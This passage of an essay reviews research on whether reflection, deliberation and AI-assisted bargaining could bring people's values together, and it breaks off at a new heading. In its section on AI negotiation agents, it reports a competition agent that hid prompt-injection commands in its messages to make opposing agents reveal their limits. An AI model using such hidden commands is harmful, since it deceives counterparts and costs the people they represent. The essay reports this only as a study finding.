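People have also done very little moral reflection so far. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare reflection to a walk. Two people who start from the same spot are still close together after ten metres, but after a hundred miles a small difference in direction will have taken them far apart. In a footnote, they model reflection as independent random walks, in which the expected distance between any two walkers grows with the square root of time.

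This is the weakest step in their argument, because it depends on the walks being independent. People who reflect will hear many of the same arguments, and something about morality or human nature might pull them towards the same conclusions. A simple calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose two people start together and take one-metre steps in random directions:

| How they walk | Typical distance apart after 100 steps | After 10,000 steps |
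|---|---|---|
| Independently | 14 m | 141 m |
| Taking nine steps in ten together | 4.5 m | 45 m |
| Independently, but also moving a tenth of the way to the same landmark before each step | 3 m | 3 m |

With a landmark, even two people who started far apart would end up about three metres from each other.

Moorhouse and MacAskill use the walk only to show, correctly, that people having similar values today is weak evidence that their values will be similar later. It is a reason to expect wide divergence only if one already believes that nothing pulls people's values together. AI could make values more similar or less. If everyone reflected with the same few models, their conclusions might stay close only because they had all absorbed the same bias. If people chose AI advisers trained in different ways, or used technology to alter their own minds, their values could drift apart faster.

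### With and without moral facts

Moral realists believe that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them. If they are right, people could converge on the truth, and Moorhouse and MacAskill agree that this would make convergence more likely. But they expect the correct view to strike most people as strange, and people who learned it might not act on it. Philosophers disagree about whether someone can sincerely believe that stealing is wrong without being at all motivated not to steal. Externalists think this is possible, in which case a whole society could learn the moral truth and carry on as before. Internalists think it is impossible, in which case people who suspect that the truth would require them to give something up have a reason to avoid learning it, much as some people avoid lectures about giving to charity.

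Anti-realists deny that there are moral truths independent of people's attitudes. Moorhouse and MacAskill focus on a version of subjectivism in which the best outcome, by a person's own lights, is the one they would prefer after ideal reflection. People would then converge only if they happened to reach the same conclusions, and they could still disagree about a great deal after correcting their errors of fact and logic. Two people could both become classical utilitarians, who want as much happiness as possible, and still disagree about which experiences are best and what sort of brain or computer should have them. They would also have to choose how to reflect, including how much weight to give their first intuitions and how far they were willing to move from their present values.

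One objection is that everyone is drawn to some experiences and repelled by others, which might give even anti-realists a common goal. Moorhouse and MacAskill reply that people often value experiences, such as intense exercise and sad films, that don't attract them or that would be unpleasant in other settings. Some readers of their drafts also objected that, after reflecting, they would simply want other people's preferences to be satisfied. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare these readers' confidence to that of a six-year-old who is sure he and his classmate will be best friends forever.

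These replies show that human nature doesn't guarantee exact agreement, but how much this matters depends on the question. Two people who would set slightly different limits on who qualifies for euthanasia could probably live with either limit. The long-run future may be different. In an earlier essay, Forethought argued that only a narrow range of futures would be nearly as good as possible. If so, two people who differ slightly about the ideal future could each see the other's version as losing most of what matters. Reflection might therefore settle many present disputes and still leave people divided over the long-run future, which is the question deferral is meant to help with.

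### Whether people would follow the advice

Even if every AI adviser reached the same moral conclusions, people might not act on them. Someone buying their partner a birthday present might strongly suspect that, after countless years of ethical reflection, they would spend the money on strangers instead. Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt that many people in this position would change their plans. They suspect that most people today would reject the idea of such reflection, expect it to leave their views unchanged, or find their fully reflective self alien. An AI could try to explain the reasoning, but a short explanation may not persuade someone of an argument that would take them a million years to appreciate. The essay compares this to explaining online privacy to a Sumerian priest.

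Some people would also limit the reflection in advance, for example by asking an AI to work out what their religion requires without questioning the religion.

Greater wealth might make people more willing to follow moral advice, because people who already have everything they want for themselves sacrifice little by giving. The way the very rich behave today supports this only weakly. Moorhouse and MacAskill estimate that billionaires give away about $50 billion a year, or 6% of what their wealth earns. Their giving is a larger share, perhaps 20–50%, of what they spend rather than reinvest.

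### A weekend of deliberation

Researchers can't run a thousand-year reflection, but they have given ordinary people a few days to think about politics in good conditions. In September 2019, 526 registered voters from across the United States met in Dallas for America in One Room. *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* (Fishkin, Siu and colleagues, 2021) describes the event as a Deliberative Poll, in which a random sample of the public answers a questionnaire, reads balanced briefing material, discusses the issues in small groups, questions experts who disagree, and then answers the same questionnaire again. Nobody asks the participants to reach a consensus, and their answers are confidential, so they have little reason to pretend to agree. A control group of 844 people answered the questions without attending.

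The voters rated 47 policy proposals from 0 to 10. Fishkin and colleagues classed 26 as extremely polarised, meaning that at least 15% of Democrats and 15% of Republicans had chosen opposite ends of the scale, and most others in each party who took a position leaned towards their own party's end. Stanford News (2021), drawing on a conference paper about the event, reported that the two parties moved closer on 22 of the 26, significantly so on 19. Participants' dislike of the other party also fell sharply.

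These were bitter national disputes, so the result is stronger evidence that deliberation can reduce disagreement than most experiments with AI mediators provide. It is weaker evidence that values converged. Stanford News reports that attitudes shifted as people learned how a policy would affect others in the room, and those effects are partly a matter of fact. According to PolicyEd (2022), participants also eventually went back to their old views, although they were more likely to take part in civil society in the long run.

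An AI adviser that people could consult every day might make such changes last longer, but accurate information alone may not be enough to change opinions. Fishkin and colleagues note that when researchers tested the parts of earlier Deliberative Polls separately, people who only received information changed their opinions little or not at all. If the same is true of information from AI, correcting people's factual beliefs will change their opinions less than optimists hope unless they also discuss the issues with someone who disagrees.

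### Agreeing on what the dispute is about

Deliberation can make a group's decisions more stable even if everyone keeps a different favourite. Suppose three voters must choose between the earlier options for a law on euthanasia: permitting euthanasia for any competent adult (P), permitting it only for the terminally ill (L), or keeping the ban (N).

| Voter | Ranking before discussion | Ranking after discussion |
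|---|---|---|
| Maya | P, L, N | P, L, N |
| Omar | L, N, P | L, N, P |
| Ruth | N, P, L | N, L, P |

Before the discussion, P beats L, L beats N and N beats P, each by two votes to one. If the group votes on two options and then puts the winner against the third, the third always wins, so whoever sets the order of the votes decides the law.

From most to least permissive, the options are P, L and N. Maya and Omar like an option less the further it is from their favourite, but Ruth ranks the middle option last. She might think that if the law permits euthanasia at all, it should not single out the dying. Suppose the discussion persuades her that the most important thing is how many deaths the law would allow. She still wants a ban, but she now prefers L to P. L then beats each of the others by two votes to one, so it wins whatever the order of the votes.

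Preferences that fit a shared scale in this way are called single-peaked. If everyone's preferences are single-peaked on the same scale, the middle voter's favourite beats every alternative, and people can see it as a compromise.

List, Luskin and colleagues (2013), in *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and the Possibility of Meaningful Democracy*, tested whether real discussions have this effect. They used nine Deliberative Polls from the United States, Britain and Australia, in which people ranked options on 13 issues. For each issue, they looked for the scale that fitted the most people's rankings and calculated the share of people it fitted. On average, that share rose by 10 percentage points, but the result depended on how much public attention the issue had already received:

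| Public attention | Number of issues | Example | Average change in the share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 7 | How Texas utilities should meet demand for electricity | +14.1 points |
| Moderate | 3 | What goals those utilities should pursue | +11.6 points |
| High | 3 | Whether Australia should become a republic | −0.6 points |

The share had less room to rise on the three prominent issues because they had fewer options, but the pattern remained when List and colleagues roughly adjusted for this.

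On nine of the 13 issues, people agreed less afterwards about which option was best. In one of the Texas polls, two people picked at random had about a 54% chance of sharing a first choice before the weekend and a 28% chance after it. But they agreed more about what the question was, as the share of people whose rankings fitted a common scale rose from 37% to 50%.

Learning seems to explain part of the effect. The share rose by 14.7 points among participants who knew the most at the end and by 5.2 points among the rest. On the prominent issues, it rose by 8 points among the better informed and fell by 11 points among the rest. An AI that helped people learn about an issue might therefore help them find a shared scale, though nobody used one in these polls.

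Many questions about the long-run future, such as how to treat digital minds, still get little public attention. If the pattern holds for them, people may find a shared scale more easily if they discuss these questions before political parties take sides, which is a reason to start early even if the decisions come much later.

But a shared scale favours some options over others. L won because Ruth gave less weight to her principle about treating people equally. The Texas options were easier to arrange on one scale, since coal is cheap and dirty, wind is clean and was then more expensive, and gas is in between. A choice about humanity's future could involve freedom, happiness, fairness and survival. Anyone who persuaded people to judge the options on only one of these would largely determine which option won.

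### Clarifying a disagreement

CONSIDER, the prototype mentioned earlier, is meant for disputes with no principled middle ground. *Can Generative AI help people navigate Radical Moral Disagreements?* bases its design on John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty*. Mill argued that an opposing view may be right or may contain part of the truth, and that even if it is completely wrong, engaging with it helps people understand their own view. People can gain these benefits without coming to agree.

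The tool takes one user through five stages:

1. The user picks a topic, such as abortion or war, and narrows it to a concrete question.
2. An AI agent asks what the user believes, why, and how strongly, then writes a summary for the user to confirm or correct.
3. Another agent uses the summary to write a profile of an opponent, including the opponent's values and main reason for rejecting the user's position.
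4. A further agent argues from that profile. It asks questions as well as raising objections, and tries to establish whether the two sides disagree about facts or about values.
5. Other AI models analyse the conversation and show the user where the two sides agreed, how readily the user admitted uncertainty, and which moral concerns came up.

The developers have the system write the opponent's profile before the argument starts because language models tend to flatter users and copy their wording. Without a fixed profile, the opponent might gradually start agreeing with the user.

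The fourth stage could help test the optimistic case. If many people used the tool and most of their disagreements turned out to be about facts, there would be more reason to expect AI to bring them together. But the prototype can't look up evidence, so it can identify a factual dispute but can't settle it.

Sixteen experts tried CONSIDER in February 2026 and discussed its risks with the developers. Users might become more entrenched if they feel the AI is attacking their identity or treat the conversation as a contest. They might also adopt the AI's description of their beliefs in place of their own, or come to prefer arguing with it to arguing with people. The developers haven't yet measured how often any of this happens. They also distrust the usual measure of success for tools that aim to reduce polarisation. Someone who moves from 7 to 4 on an opinion scale after talking to a chatbot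 may have reconsidered, but may also be tired or deferring to the chatbot.

### Living together without convergence

Some researchers think people should not plan on convergence. In *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing, ever-changing, patchy, and polychrome quilt*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) reject what they call the Axiom of Rational Convergence, the idea that with enough time, information and freedom from bias, rational people would all arrive at the same ethics. Most of these researchers work at Google DeepMind, but they present the paper as their own opinions. The title comes from the philosopher Richard Rorty, who compared moral progress to sewing together a large patchwork quilt rather than getting a clearer view of a deep truth.

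Leibo and colleagues argue that conventions, norms and institutions hold societies together, and that people can follow them without sharing values. Strangers obey the same traffic laws, and rival parties pass laws in the same legislature. Someone may accept a court's ruling because the process seems legitimate, obey a law they dislike because the state enforces it, or follow a rule out of habit. For AI, Leibo and colleagues recommend many specialised systems that different communities can adapt, overseen by several overlapping authorities, instead of one system aligned with a single set of human values.

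People with deep and lasting disagreements have often managed to live together, which supports what Leibo and colleagues say about coexistence. History can't show that people would still disagree after ideal reflection, because nobody has ever reflected under ideal conditions. Leibo and colleagues don't need that stronger claim, and they treat convergence as something to study rather than assume. They also make the bold claim that standards of evidence depend on culture, as other norms do. They accept that better information can resolve some disputes, but if they are right about evidence, it may be hard to use AI even to correct factual errors, because some people won't accept the sources it relies on.

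Stable coexistence can also leave serious wrongs in place, especially when the victims have no power. One of the paper's examples of an institution at work is the US government's enforcement of racial desegregation after *Brown v. Board of Education*, when the state made people who disagreed live by one side's values. Institutions can spare people from having to agree on everything, but someone still has to decide which rules those institutions will enforce.

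Coexistence also requires that nobody can ignore the institutions. Leibo and colleagues think the fundamental danger from advanced AI is that one person, company, AI system or coalition could gain enough power to override everyone else. They want to spread authority across many centres, so that groups continue to depend on each other and have practical reasons to compromise.

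## Can bargaining replace agreement on values?

Groups that depend on each other can settle many disputes without sharing values if they can find terms that each prefers to continuing the dispute. AI could make such terms much easier to find. But easier bargaining would leave the stronger side with its advantage, and it wouldn't stop people from making threats or breaking promises. Some people are also offended by bargaining over what they value most.

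### Coase's argument

The economist Ronald Coase argued that people can often deal with the harm they do each other by bargaining privately. Suppose a factory's smoke costs a neighbour £500 a year, and a filter would cost the factory £300 a year. If the neighbour has a legal right to clean air, the factory will fit the filter, because compensating the neighbour would cost more. If the factory has a right to pollute, the neighbour can offer it £400 to fit the filter, and both end up £100 better off. The factory fits the filter in either case, and the law only determines who pays.

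Bargaining works only if transaction costs are low. If a lawyer charged £250 a year to draw up and enforce the contract, the fee would exceed the £200 the two of them would gain, and the smoke would continue. With thousands of neighbours the costs are usually far higher, which is one reason governments regulate smoke instead.

*Coasean Bargaining at Scale*, by Seb Krier, makes an ambitious case that AI could remove most of these costs. Krier leads a policy team at Google DeepMind but writes in a personal capacity. He imagines that everyone has an AI delegate that knows their preferences in detail and can negotiate with millions of other delegates almost instantly. If a child on a street had asthma, the parents' delegate would quote a high price for letting a diesel lorry through, and the lorry's delegate would compare that price with the cost of another route. If a neighbour in labour needed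 to reach a hospital, everyone's delegates would drop their prices. Ten thousand residents could form a coalition in moments and name a single price for accepting a factory's emissions.

Most of these examples concern interests, such as clean air, quiet and the value of a house. Krier would give each person an equal vote on what he calls community values, instead of letting the highest bidder win. He would have the state prohibit catastrophic risks, such as engineered pandemics, rather than let anyone bargain over them. So even in his proposal, votes and laws would have to settle some disputes about values.

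Before neighbours can bargain over noise, someone also has to decide whether people have a right to make noise or a right not to hear it. Krier accepts that this choice can change the outcome as well as who pays. A poor farmer might sell a factory the right to pollute because he needs the cash, and people usually demand more to give up a right than they would pay to acquire it. Krier would start from existing law and let democratic politics change it. That is reasonable for noise, but the euthanasia dispute is mostly about which right people should start with.

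### Moral trade

Ord (2015), in *Moral Trade*, describes how people could bargain over moral views themselves. Suppose supporters of euthanasia want every hospital to offer it, opponents want to prosecute relatives who help a patient travel abroad for it, and each side agrees to drop its demand. If each demand is worth 2 to the side making it, and getting rid of it is worth 5 to the other side, then each side loses 2 and gains 5, a net gain of 3 by its own values. Both sides gain without changing their minds about euthanasia, because each cares more about stopping the other's demand than about achieving its own.

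Ord's own examples are more personal. Victoria, a vegetarian, starts giving 1% of her income to fight poverty. In return, her friend Paul, who cares about poverty but doesn't think animals matter morally, stops eating meat. Rebecca and Christopher were each about to give $1,000 to opposite sides of a campaign over gun control. They realise that their donations would roughly cancel out, so they both give the money to Oxfam instead. This trade works because they agree that Oxfam is worth supporting.

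Many people say they would accept a trade like Rebecca and Christopher's. Pelc (2025) surveyed 2,244 Americans for *Who's Afraid of Moral Trade?*, an early draft. Each imagined having $100 to give to a political cause and meeting someone about to give $100 to the opposite cause. Of those asked about Democratic and Republican causes, 86.2% said they would agree to both giving the money to a charity such as a children's hospital instead. Of those asked about pro-choice and pro-life causes, 73% said they would. People with stronger views were less willing.

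No money changed hands in the survey, and forgoing a $100 donation is a much smaller concession than accepting an abortion law one thinks is wrong. Real attempts have had mixed results. Before the 2012 US election, a website called Repledge planned to match opposing political donations and send the money to charity, but it never carried out a trade. Ord suspects legal problems, while Pelc blames a lack of funds. Vote-swapping websites were more successful. In the 2000 presidential election, they let Ralph Nader supporters in closely fought states trade votes with Al Gore supporters in safe states, each voting for the other's candidate. Thousands used such sites in 2000 and 2004, and a federal appeals court later ruled the practice legal.

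Pelc also describes an ideal case in which trade would fully replace agreement. Each person cares intensely about one issue, everyone else is indifferent to it, and bargaining takes no time, effort or money. People could then exchange promises to act on each other's issues, and they would all do as well as if they had shared a single cause from the start.

Political polarisation moves societies away from this ideal. As people's views on climate, religion and guns line up with their party, there are fewer issues that one side cares about a great deal and the other hardly at all. Even perfect trade would not fully satisfy people. Pelc points out that someone who thinks others are acting wrongly would rather they saw that it is wrong than have to keep trading for their cooperation.

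### Satisfying several moral views with the same resources

Sometimes people can do better than swapping concessions. In Forethought's essay on convergence, Moorhouse and MacAskill imagine one group that cares only about bliss and another that cares mainly about wisdom. If they split the resources equally and each pursued its own goal, each might get half of what it wanted. They could instead create one society whose members were very blissful and very wise. If each group considered this society 90% as good as its own ideal, each would get 90% of what it wanted.

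Some views also take few resources to satisfy. Suppose most people want a much better version of ordinary human life, for which one galaxy is plenty, while a minority wants as much happiness as possible. If the majority got the Milky Way and the minority got every other reachable galaxy, both would consider the result close to ideal.

It is harder to find one arrangement that suits a hundred moral views. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* proposes a kind of deal that works better with more people. A moral public good is something that many people want to exist for moral reasons, such as an end to factory farming. In the paper's example, each of a million people owns a distant galaxy. Each can fill it with simulated copies of themselves, which nobody else values, or with flourishing civilisations, which everyone values a little. People value their own copies 1,000 times as much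 as the same quantity of flourishing civilisations. If a galaxy full of flourishing civilisations is worth 1 to each person, the results are:

| What people do | Value to each person |
|---|---|
| Everyone makes copies of themselves | 1,000 |
| Everyone creates flourishing civilisations | 1,000,000 |
| One person makes copies and the others create civilisations | 1,000,999 for the person who makes copies |

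People who cooperate get a thousand times as much of what they value, although none of them cares much about the shared good. The gain depends on how many people take part, and with fewer than 1,000 the deal would not be worth making. Forethought sees this as a reason to spread power widely.

The last row of the table shows why such deals tend to fail. Each person does best by making copies while everyone else pays for the shared good, and people who don't pay still get the satisfaction of knowing that it exists. Forethought's researchers were at first optimistic that advanced AI would let people solve this with voluntary contracts, but they now find the problem surprisingly hard to escape. People might even alter their own minds to stop valuing the shared good, so that they had no reason to contribute. The researchers have more confidence in taxation, which relies on a government to compel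 people to pay.

The example also depends on people's preferences. If people devoted a fixed share of their wealth to moral causes whatever the price, as their behaviour today might suggest, a deal that made the shared good cheaper wouldn't lead them to spend more on it. They would also need to agree on what counts as flourishing. A moral public good requires people to share at least one value, so it reduces how much they need to agree on but doesn't remove the need for agreement.

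### Who gets more from a deal

Two sides can both gain from a deal and still argue over how to divide the gains. In 1950 the mathematician John Nash proposed a rule for this that economists still use. It starts from each side's disagreement point, which is what that side gets if they reach no deal. The rule selects the division that maximises this product:

(A's share − A's disagreement point) × (B's share − B's disagreement point)

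Suppose A and B have 100 units to divide. If both would get nothing without a deal, the rule gives them 50 each, since 50 × 50 = 2,500 is larger than the product for any other division. If A could get 40 without a deal and B would still get nothing, the rule gives A 70 and B 30, since (70 − 40) × (30 − 0) = 900 is now the largest product. An equal split would produce only (50 − 40) × (50 − 0) = 500.

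To see what cheaper bargaining would change, suppose that reaching a deal uses up some of the 100 units:

| Cost of bargaining | A gets | B gets | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 or more (no deal) | 40 | 0 | 40 |
| 20 | 60 | 20 | 40 |
| 0 | 70 | 30 | 40 |

An AI that removed the cost would make both sides better off, and B would gain a lot if the alternative was no deal. But A would stay 40 units ahead. Nash's rule takes the disagreement points as given, whether A's advantage comes from hard work, an army or a law that already favours A.

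Waiting could also make people harder to satisfy. Moorhouse and MacAskill note that a bargain struck now might give many people most of what they want, because they mainly want things like comfort and security, and a limited amount of these is enough. Once people are very rich, they will already have those things, and their remaining wants may have no limit. Later negotiators could therefore have much better tools and still leave the parties less satisfied.

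### Hidden preferences

Nash's rule assumes that each side knows how much the other values everything being negotiated. In practice, people have a reason to exaggerate. In the euthanasia trade, opponents might claim that they would lose 4 instead of 2 by dropping their demand, and hold out for a further concession. Supporters might do the same, and the trade could fail even though both sides would have gained from it.

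The economists Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that no negotiating procedure can completely solve this problem. Their theorem concerns a buyer and a seller who each know only what an item is worth to them, and who can't be sure beforehand that a trade is worthwhile. If both are free to walk away and no outsider subsidises the deal, no procedure can guarantee that they make every trade that would benefit them both. The proof covers all possible procedures, so more intelligent negotiators can't avoid this limit.

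The losses can be fairly small, though. Suppose the lowest price the seller would accept and the highest price the buyer would pay are each equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 100. Under the best possible procedure, they trade only if the buyer's highest price exceeds the seller's lowest price by at least 25. They miss about 44% of the worthwhile trades, but lose only about 16% of the total possible benefit, because the missed trades are the ones with the least to gain.

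AI could reduce the losses further if it let people prove what they wanted. An AI auditor might examine a company's accounts and confirm how much a concession would cost it. It is less clear what evidence an auditor could use to establish how much someone cares about euthanasia.

Ord identifies a related problem with moral trade, which he calls counterfactual trust. Paul needs to know that Victoria wouldn't have given more to charity anyway, and Victoria may not know this herself. The prospect of a trade might also encourage bad habits. Someone who thinks animals don't matter could start eating meat in the hope that a vegetarian will pay him to stop. Ord argues that this is unlikely to make moral trade harmful overall, because people would stop making offers if they thought the offers did more harm than good. But they would then lose the benefits of those trades too.

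Krier considers residents who demand absurd prices for letting a developer build near their homes. He suggests that they all privately tell a program the least they would accept, and that the program then makes the developer a single offer. He thinks exaggerating would only risk losing the deal, because everyone would receive the same price. That claim holds only if no resident's answer affects the price. If the price has to satisfy the most demanding resident, that resident can raise it by exaggerating.

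Krier also suggests charging people a regular fee proportional to the price they name. That might stop someone from bluffing about the value of a house. But if the fee were applied to moral convictions, it would charge the most to people who sincerely believe that no payment would be enough.

### Promises that nobody can enforce

Even when people agree on terms, they may not keep to them. Pelc models the donation swap as a game in which both people are better off if they keep their word, but each is tempted to cheat. To put invented numbers on it, suppose each person counts $100 for their own party as +3, $100 for the other party as −3, and $100 for the children's hospital as +1. One person's results are:

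| | The other person keeps the promise | The other person secretly gives to their party |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the promise | 2 | −2 |
| Secretly give to own party | 4 | 0 |

Whatever the other person does, a person gains 2 more by cheating than by keeping the promise. This gain increases with the strength of a person's feelings, so the most committed partisans are the most tempted to cheat. Someone's moral theory may even require it. Ord observes that most forms of consequentialism would require people to break their side of the deal if cheating had no penalty and wouldn't damage their reputation.

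Ord suggests ways to enforce ordinary trades without advanced technology. People can show each other receipts once a year and end the arrangement if someone has cheated, or deposit money that they lose if they break the deal. Moorhouse and MacAskill expect superintelligence to make contracts practically unbreakable.

These remedies may fail if one party is powerful enough to ignore or take over whatever enforces the contract. Krier discusses a version of this problem that he credits to the economist Daron Acemoglu, in which a ruler can't credibly promise not to abuse power later because no higher authority can enforce the promise. Suppose a government in a crisis offers a religious minority lasting autonomy in exchange for its support. The minority may refuse because it expects the government to withdraw the autonomy once the crisis is over. Both would have preferred the deal, but a mediator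 couldn't save it by finding better terms.

Krier replies that public records of every agreement would make broken promises more damaging to politicians, and that automated audits could expose corruption. But exposure works only if someone can punish the offender. Uber made its promises to the Taiwanese government at a public meeting but didn't keep them all.

The parties might do better to arrange enforcement while they still need each other. Each could keep control of something the other needs, such as part of a supply of computer chips, and release it in stages as the other complies. They would need ways of checking compliance that both trusted, and they would have to act before either could manage without the other. They could therefore lose the chance to make a lasting deal if they wait for better bargaining tools.

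### Threats

A party can also improve its share by making the other side's disagreement point worse. Suppose again that A and B have 100 units to divide and would both get nothing without a deal. A then convinces B that it will do B 40 units' worth of harm if they don't reach a deal. B's disagreement point falls to −40, and Nash's rule now gives A 70 and B 30. A gains 20 units without contributing anything or carrying out the threat.

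Strong moral values can make people easier to threaten. Moorhouse and MacAskill give the example of Bob, who cares about animals, and Alice, who doesn't. Alice can threaten to mistreat large numbers of animals unless Bob gives her some of his resources. If Bob cared only about his own comfort, this threat would not affect him.

The damage would be worst if people carried out their threats. On some moral views, bad outcomes matter more than good ones of the same size, or take fewer resources to produce. Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that if one of those views is correct, using even a small fraction of the world's resources to carry out threats could destroy most of the value of the future. They add that they haven't studied the subject closely. There is little public research on it, partly because publicising it might prompt people to make threats.

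Better commitment technology wouldn't necessarily help. If AI let people bind themselves to keep promises, it would probably also let them bind themselves to carry out threats, which would make their threats more believable. Bob could use the same technology to commit never to pay, which would leave Alice with less to gain from threatening him. But if she had already committed to her threat, the animals would suffer anyway.

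A law against threats would avoid this race if people agreed to it before bargaining started. Moorhouse and MacAskill think that preventing threats deserves considerable effort even if it has serious drawbacks, but they are not sure that every group would accept such a law or that it would last. People would also have to agree on what counts as a threat. If a church says it will close its hospitals unless they are exempt from providing euthanasia, its opponents may call that blackmail, while the church sees it as refusing to take part in a wrong.

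### Views with no limit

Someone who wants as much happiness as possible may think that twice the resources would produce twice the value, however much happiness already exists. Suppose two groups hold different views of this kind and each controls half the resources. Each can achieve 50% of its ideal alone. Trade can at most double that, and only if the groups find a single use of the resources that both consider almost perfect. Moorhouse and MacAskill think this is unlikely if each view has a very specific ideal.

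Groups with similar values may have the least to offer each other. Annie and Bob both care most about worship, but they worship different gods, and no act of worship can honour both. Either of them could probably make a better deal with Claudia, who mostly cares about the environment.

Groups could also leave the choice to chance. Ord imagines two people who could achieve more by working together on one person's project, but who each slightly prefer their own. They could toss a coin to decide which project to pursue. But for groups that see no limit to the value of extra resources, a 50% chance of controlling everything is worth no more than half the resources for certain, so the toss would help only if combining the resources produced more in total.

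Moral public goods are a more promising answer, because the gains can far exceed a doubling as more people join. The groups must again share some secondary value and resist the temptation to leave the contributing to others. Groups can also set aside the small amount of resources needed to satisfy people with limited demands, so that a conflict between views with unlimited demands doesn't deprive everyone else of a good future.

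Unlimited views are unusual now, but Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest they could become more common as people grow richer and reflect with the help of AI. If so, waiting would give people better tools for bargaining but make their values harder to bargain over.

### Sacred values

Ginges, Atran and colleagues (2007) found in *Sacred bounds on rational resolution of violent political conflict* that some people become less willing to accept a deal as the offer improves, contrary to what economic models of bargaining assume. They surveyed 601 Jewish settlers in the West Bank and Gaza, 535 Palestinian refugees and 719 Palestinian students, half of whom identified with Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad.

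The researchers first separated people who merely opposed a compromise from those who held the issue sacred, meaning they would not trade it away however much their people gained. By this test, 46% of the settlers held the land sacred. Among the students, 54% held the status of Jerusalem and the refugees' right to return to their former homes in Israel sacred, and around 80% of the refugees held the right of return sacred.

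Each person then read one of three versions of a hypothetical peace deal, chosen at random. In one experiment, the settlers saw these terms:

| Version | Terms |
|---|---|
| Basic | Israel gives up 99% of the West Bank and takes in no refugees, and there are two states |
| With a material offer | The same, and the United States pays Israel $1 billion a year for 100 years |
| With a symbolic concession | The same as the basic version, and the Palestinians give up their claim to a right of return, which is sacred to them |

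The material offer reduced opposition among people who didn't hold the issue sacred, as an economist would expect. Among those who did, it increased anger, disgust and support for violent opposition to the deal. The pattern was the same when the extra benefit was a life free of war instead of money.

The symbolic concession had the opposite effect. Among settlers who held the land sacred, it cut the odds of intense support for violence by about three-quarters compared with the basic deal, though it gave them almost nothing in practice, since Israel would take in no refugees under any version. Among Palestinian students with sacred values, a symbolic concession from Israel cut the odds of expressing intense anger and disgust by about half. The concessions didn't make people more confident that the deal would succeed, so their effect seems to have come from the gesture itself.

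The deals were hypothetical, and people might respond differently to a real one. Most of the statistical tests looked for an effect only in the predicted direction, which makes a result more likely to count as significant. But the participants had a personal stake in a bitter conflict, and the pattern appeared in all three groups. This makes the study more relevant to deep value disagreements than experiments in which strangers discuss a policy for fifteen minutes.

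People can still bargain when sacred values are at stake, then, but those values change what they can usefully offer. Ginges and colleagues quote Ghazi Hamad, a Hamas leader, who said in 2006 that if Israel apologised for what happened to the Palestinians in 1948, the two sides could talk about negotiating over the right of return. *Reframing Sacred Values*, which combines these surveys with interviews with leaders in the conflict, likewise suggests that changing how people describe a sacred issue can open a way to a settlement.

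Pelc's results also suggest that people's willingness to make moral trades depends on how the trades are presented. Most people would swap donations over abortion when the money went to a charity and nobody gained personally from compromising their principles. But people became less willing after reading how members of Congress trade votes, especially those who judge actions by duties rather than results. Pelc had expected the comparison to make moral trade seem normal, but it may have reminded people of what they dislike about political deals.

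A negotiating system that only searched for the right price could therefore make a dispute over sacred values worse. If supporters of euthanasia offered extra money for palliative care in exchange for opponents' votes, the opponents might see it as a bribe. They might respond better if supporters publicly acknowledged that some patients could feel pressure to die. An AI mediator could look for gestures like this, but it might also make them less convincing. In a comment on Krier's essay, a reader points out that some transaction costs are useful because people reveal what they really want by bearing them. For example, a leader who has fought their own party to deliver an apology shows more commitment than one who delivers an apology an AI drafted in seconds.

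Some demands also cannot be met with symbolic gestures. *What Sustains Wars* quotes a 2009 interview with Ramadan Shallah, then the leader of Palestinian Islamic Jihad, who said he would never accept the existence of a state of Israel. Israel could apologise or recognise Palestinian rights, but neither would resolve his objection to its existence.

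## How well do AI agents negotiate for people?

Krier's proposal depends on AI delegates that can find out what people want and bargain for it. In tests, AI agents have traded goods fairly competently, though people with weaker agents tended to get worse prices. There is much less evidence about agents that represent people's opinions, but one public trial suggests that these agents make their users sound more alike than they are.

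### The steps of a delegated negotiation

Suppose a tenant asks an agent to negotiate a new lease. The work has four steps, and each can go wrong:

1. The agent learns what the tenant wants, usually by interviewing her. She may not be able to put all of it into words, and the agent may misunderstand what she does say.
2. The agent exchanges offers with the landlord's agent. It may give away the highest rent she would pay, concede too soon, or keep haggling long after the landlord has made a final offer.
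3. The agent returns with a proposal. The rent may be higher than she allowed, or the summary may leave out a term she would have objected to.
4. The tenant approves or rejects the deal. She may approve it without reading it, and she can't easily tell whether a better agent would have got her more.

The first step is harder when people care about many things. In *The Coasean Singularity*, Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues compare a home seller, who mostly cares about price and speed, with a buyer, who may care about dozens of things, including the schools, the commute and the layout. They also think agents will have to learn when to act alone and when to ask. An agent that asks about everything saves its user little time, but one that never asks may commit her to something she would have refused.

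### Friendly, tough and well-prepared agents

In *Advancing AI Negotiations*, Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues (2025) ran a competition at MIT to find out which bargaining styles work for AI. They asked 253 people to write instructions for an agent. All the agents ran on the same small model, GPT-4o-mini, so only the instructions differed. Each agent negotiated with every other agent over the price of a chair, the terms of a lease, and a job offer. The first version of the paper reports about 120,000 negotiations, and MIT Sloan reports more than 180,000 for the later journal version.

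Agents with friendly instructions reached deals more often. In the lease and job negotiations, where both sides could gain by giving way on the issues they cared less about, this earned them more points overall. But when they reached a deal, they got slightly worse terms than other agents. Tough agents got better terms, but their deals created less value for the two sides to share.

The agent that claimed the most value for itself cheated through prompt injection, hiding commands in its messages that made other agents reveal their bargaining positions. Whenever an opponent then offered less than it had revealed, the agent asked, "how am I supposed to do that?" The other agents rated it among the worst 4% to deal with. The agent with the best combined results had instructions to prepare thoroughly, including by working out its own limits and the other side's likely priorities, and to keep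 these notes secret. It reached a deal in 81% of its negotiations and ranked near the top for value created, value claimed and the other side's satisfaction.

The people who wrote friendly instructions may also have written better ones in other ways, so the competition doesn't prove that friendliness caused the extra deals. More deals aren't always better, because a person defending a moral principle may prefer no deal to a bad one, and an agent that is good at avoiding deadlock could give away too much. The hidden commands are a more obvious danger, because an opponent who knows the least someone would accept can offer that and keep the rest of the gains.

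In *Strategic tradeoffs between humans and AI in multi-agent bargaining*, Qian, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared people with several leading language models in the same bargaining games and found that the two groups achieved similar gains overall. Custom-built programs that calculated probabilities gained the most by making aggressive offers, though the other players often rejected them.

### Unequal agents

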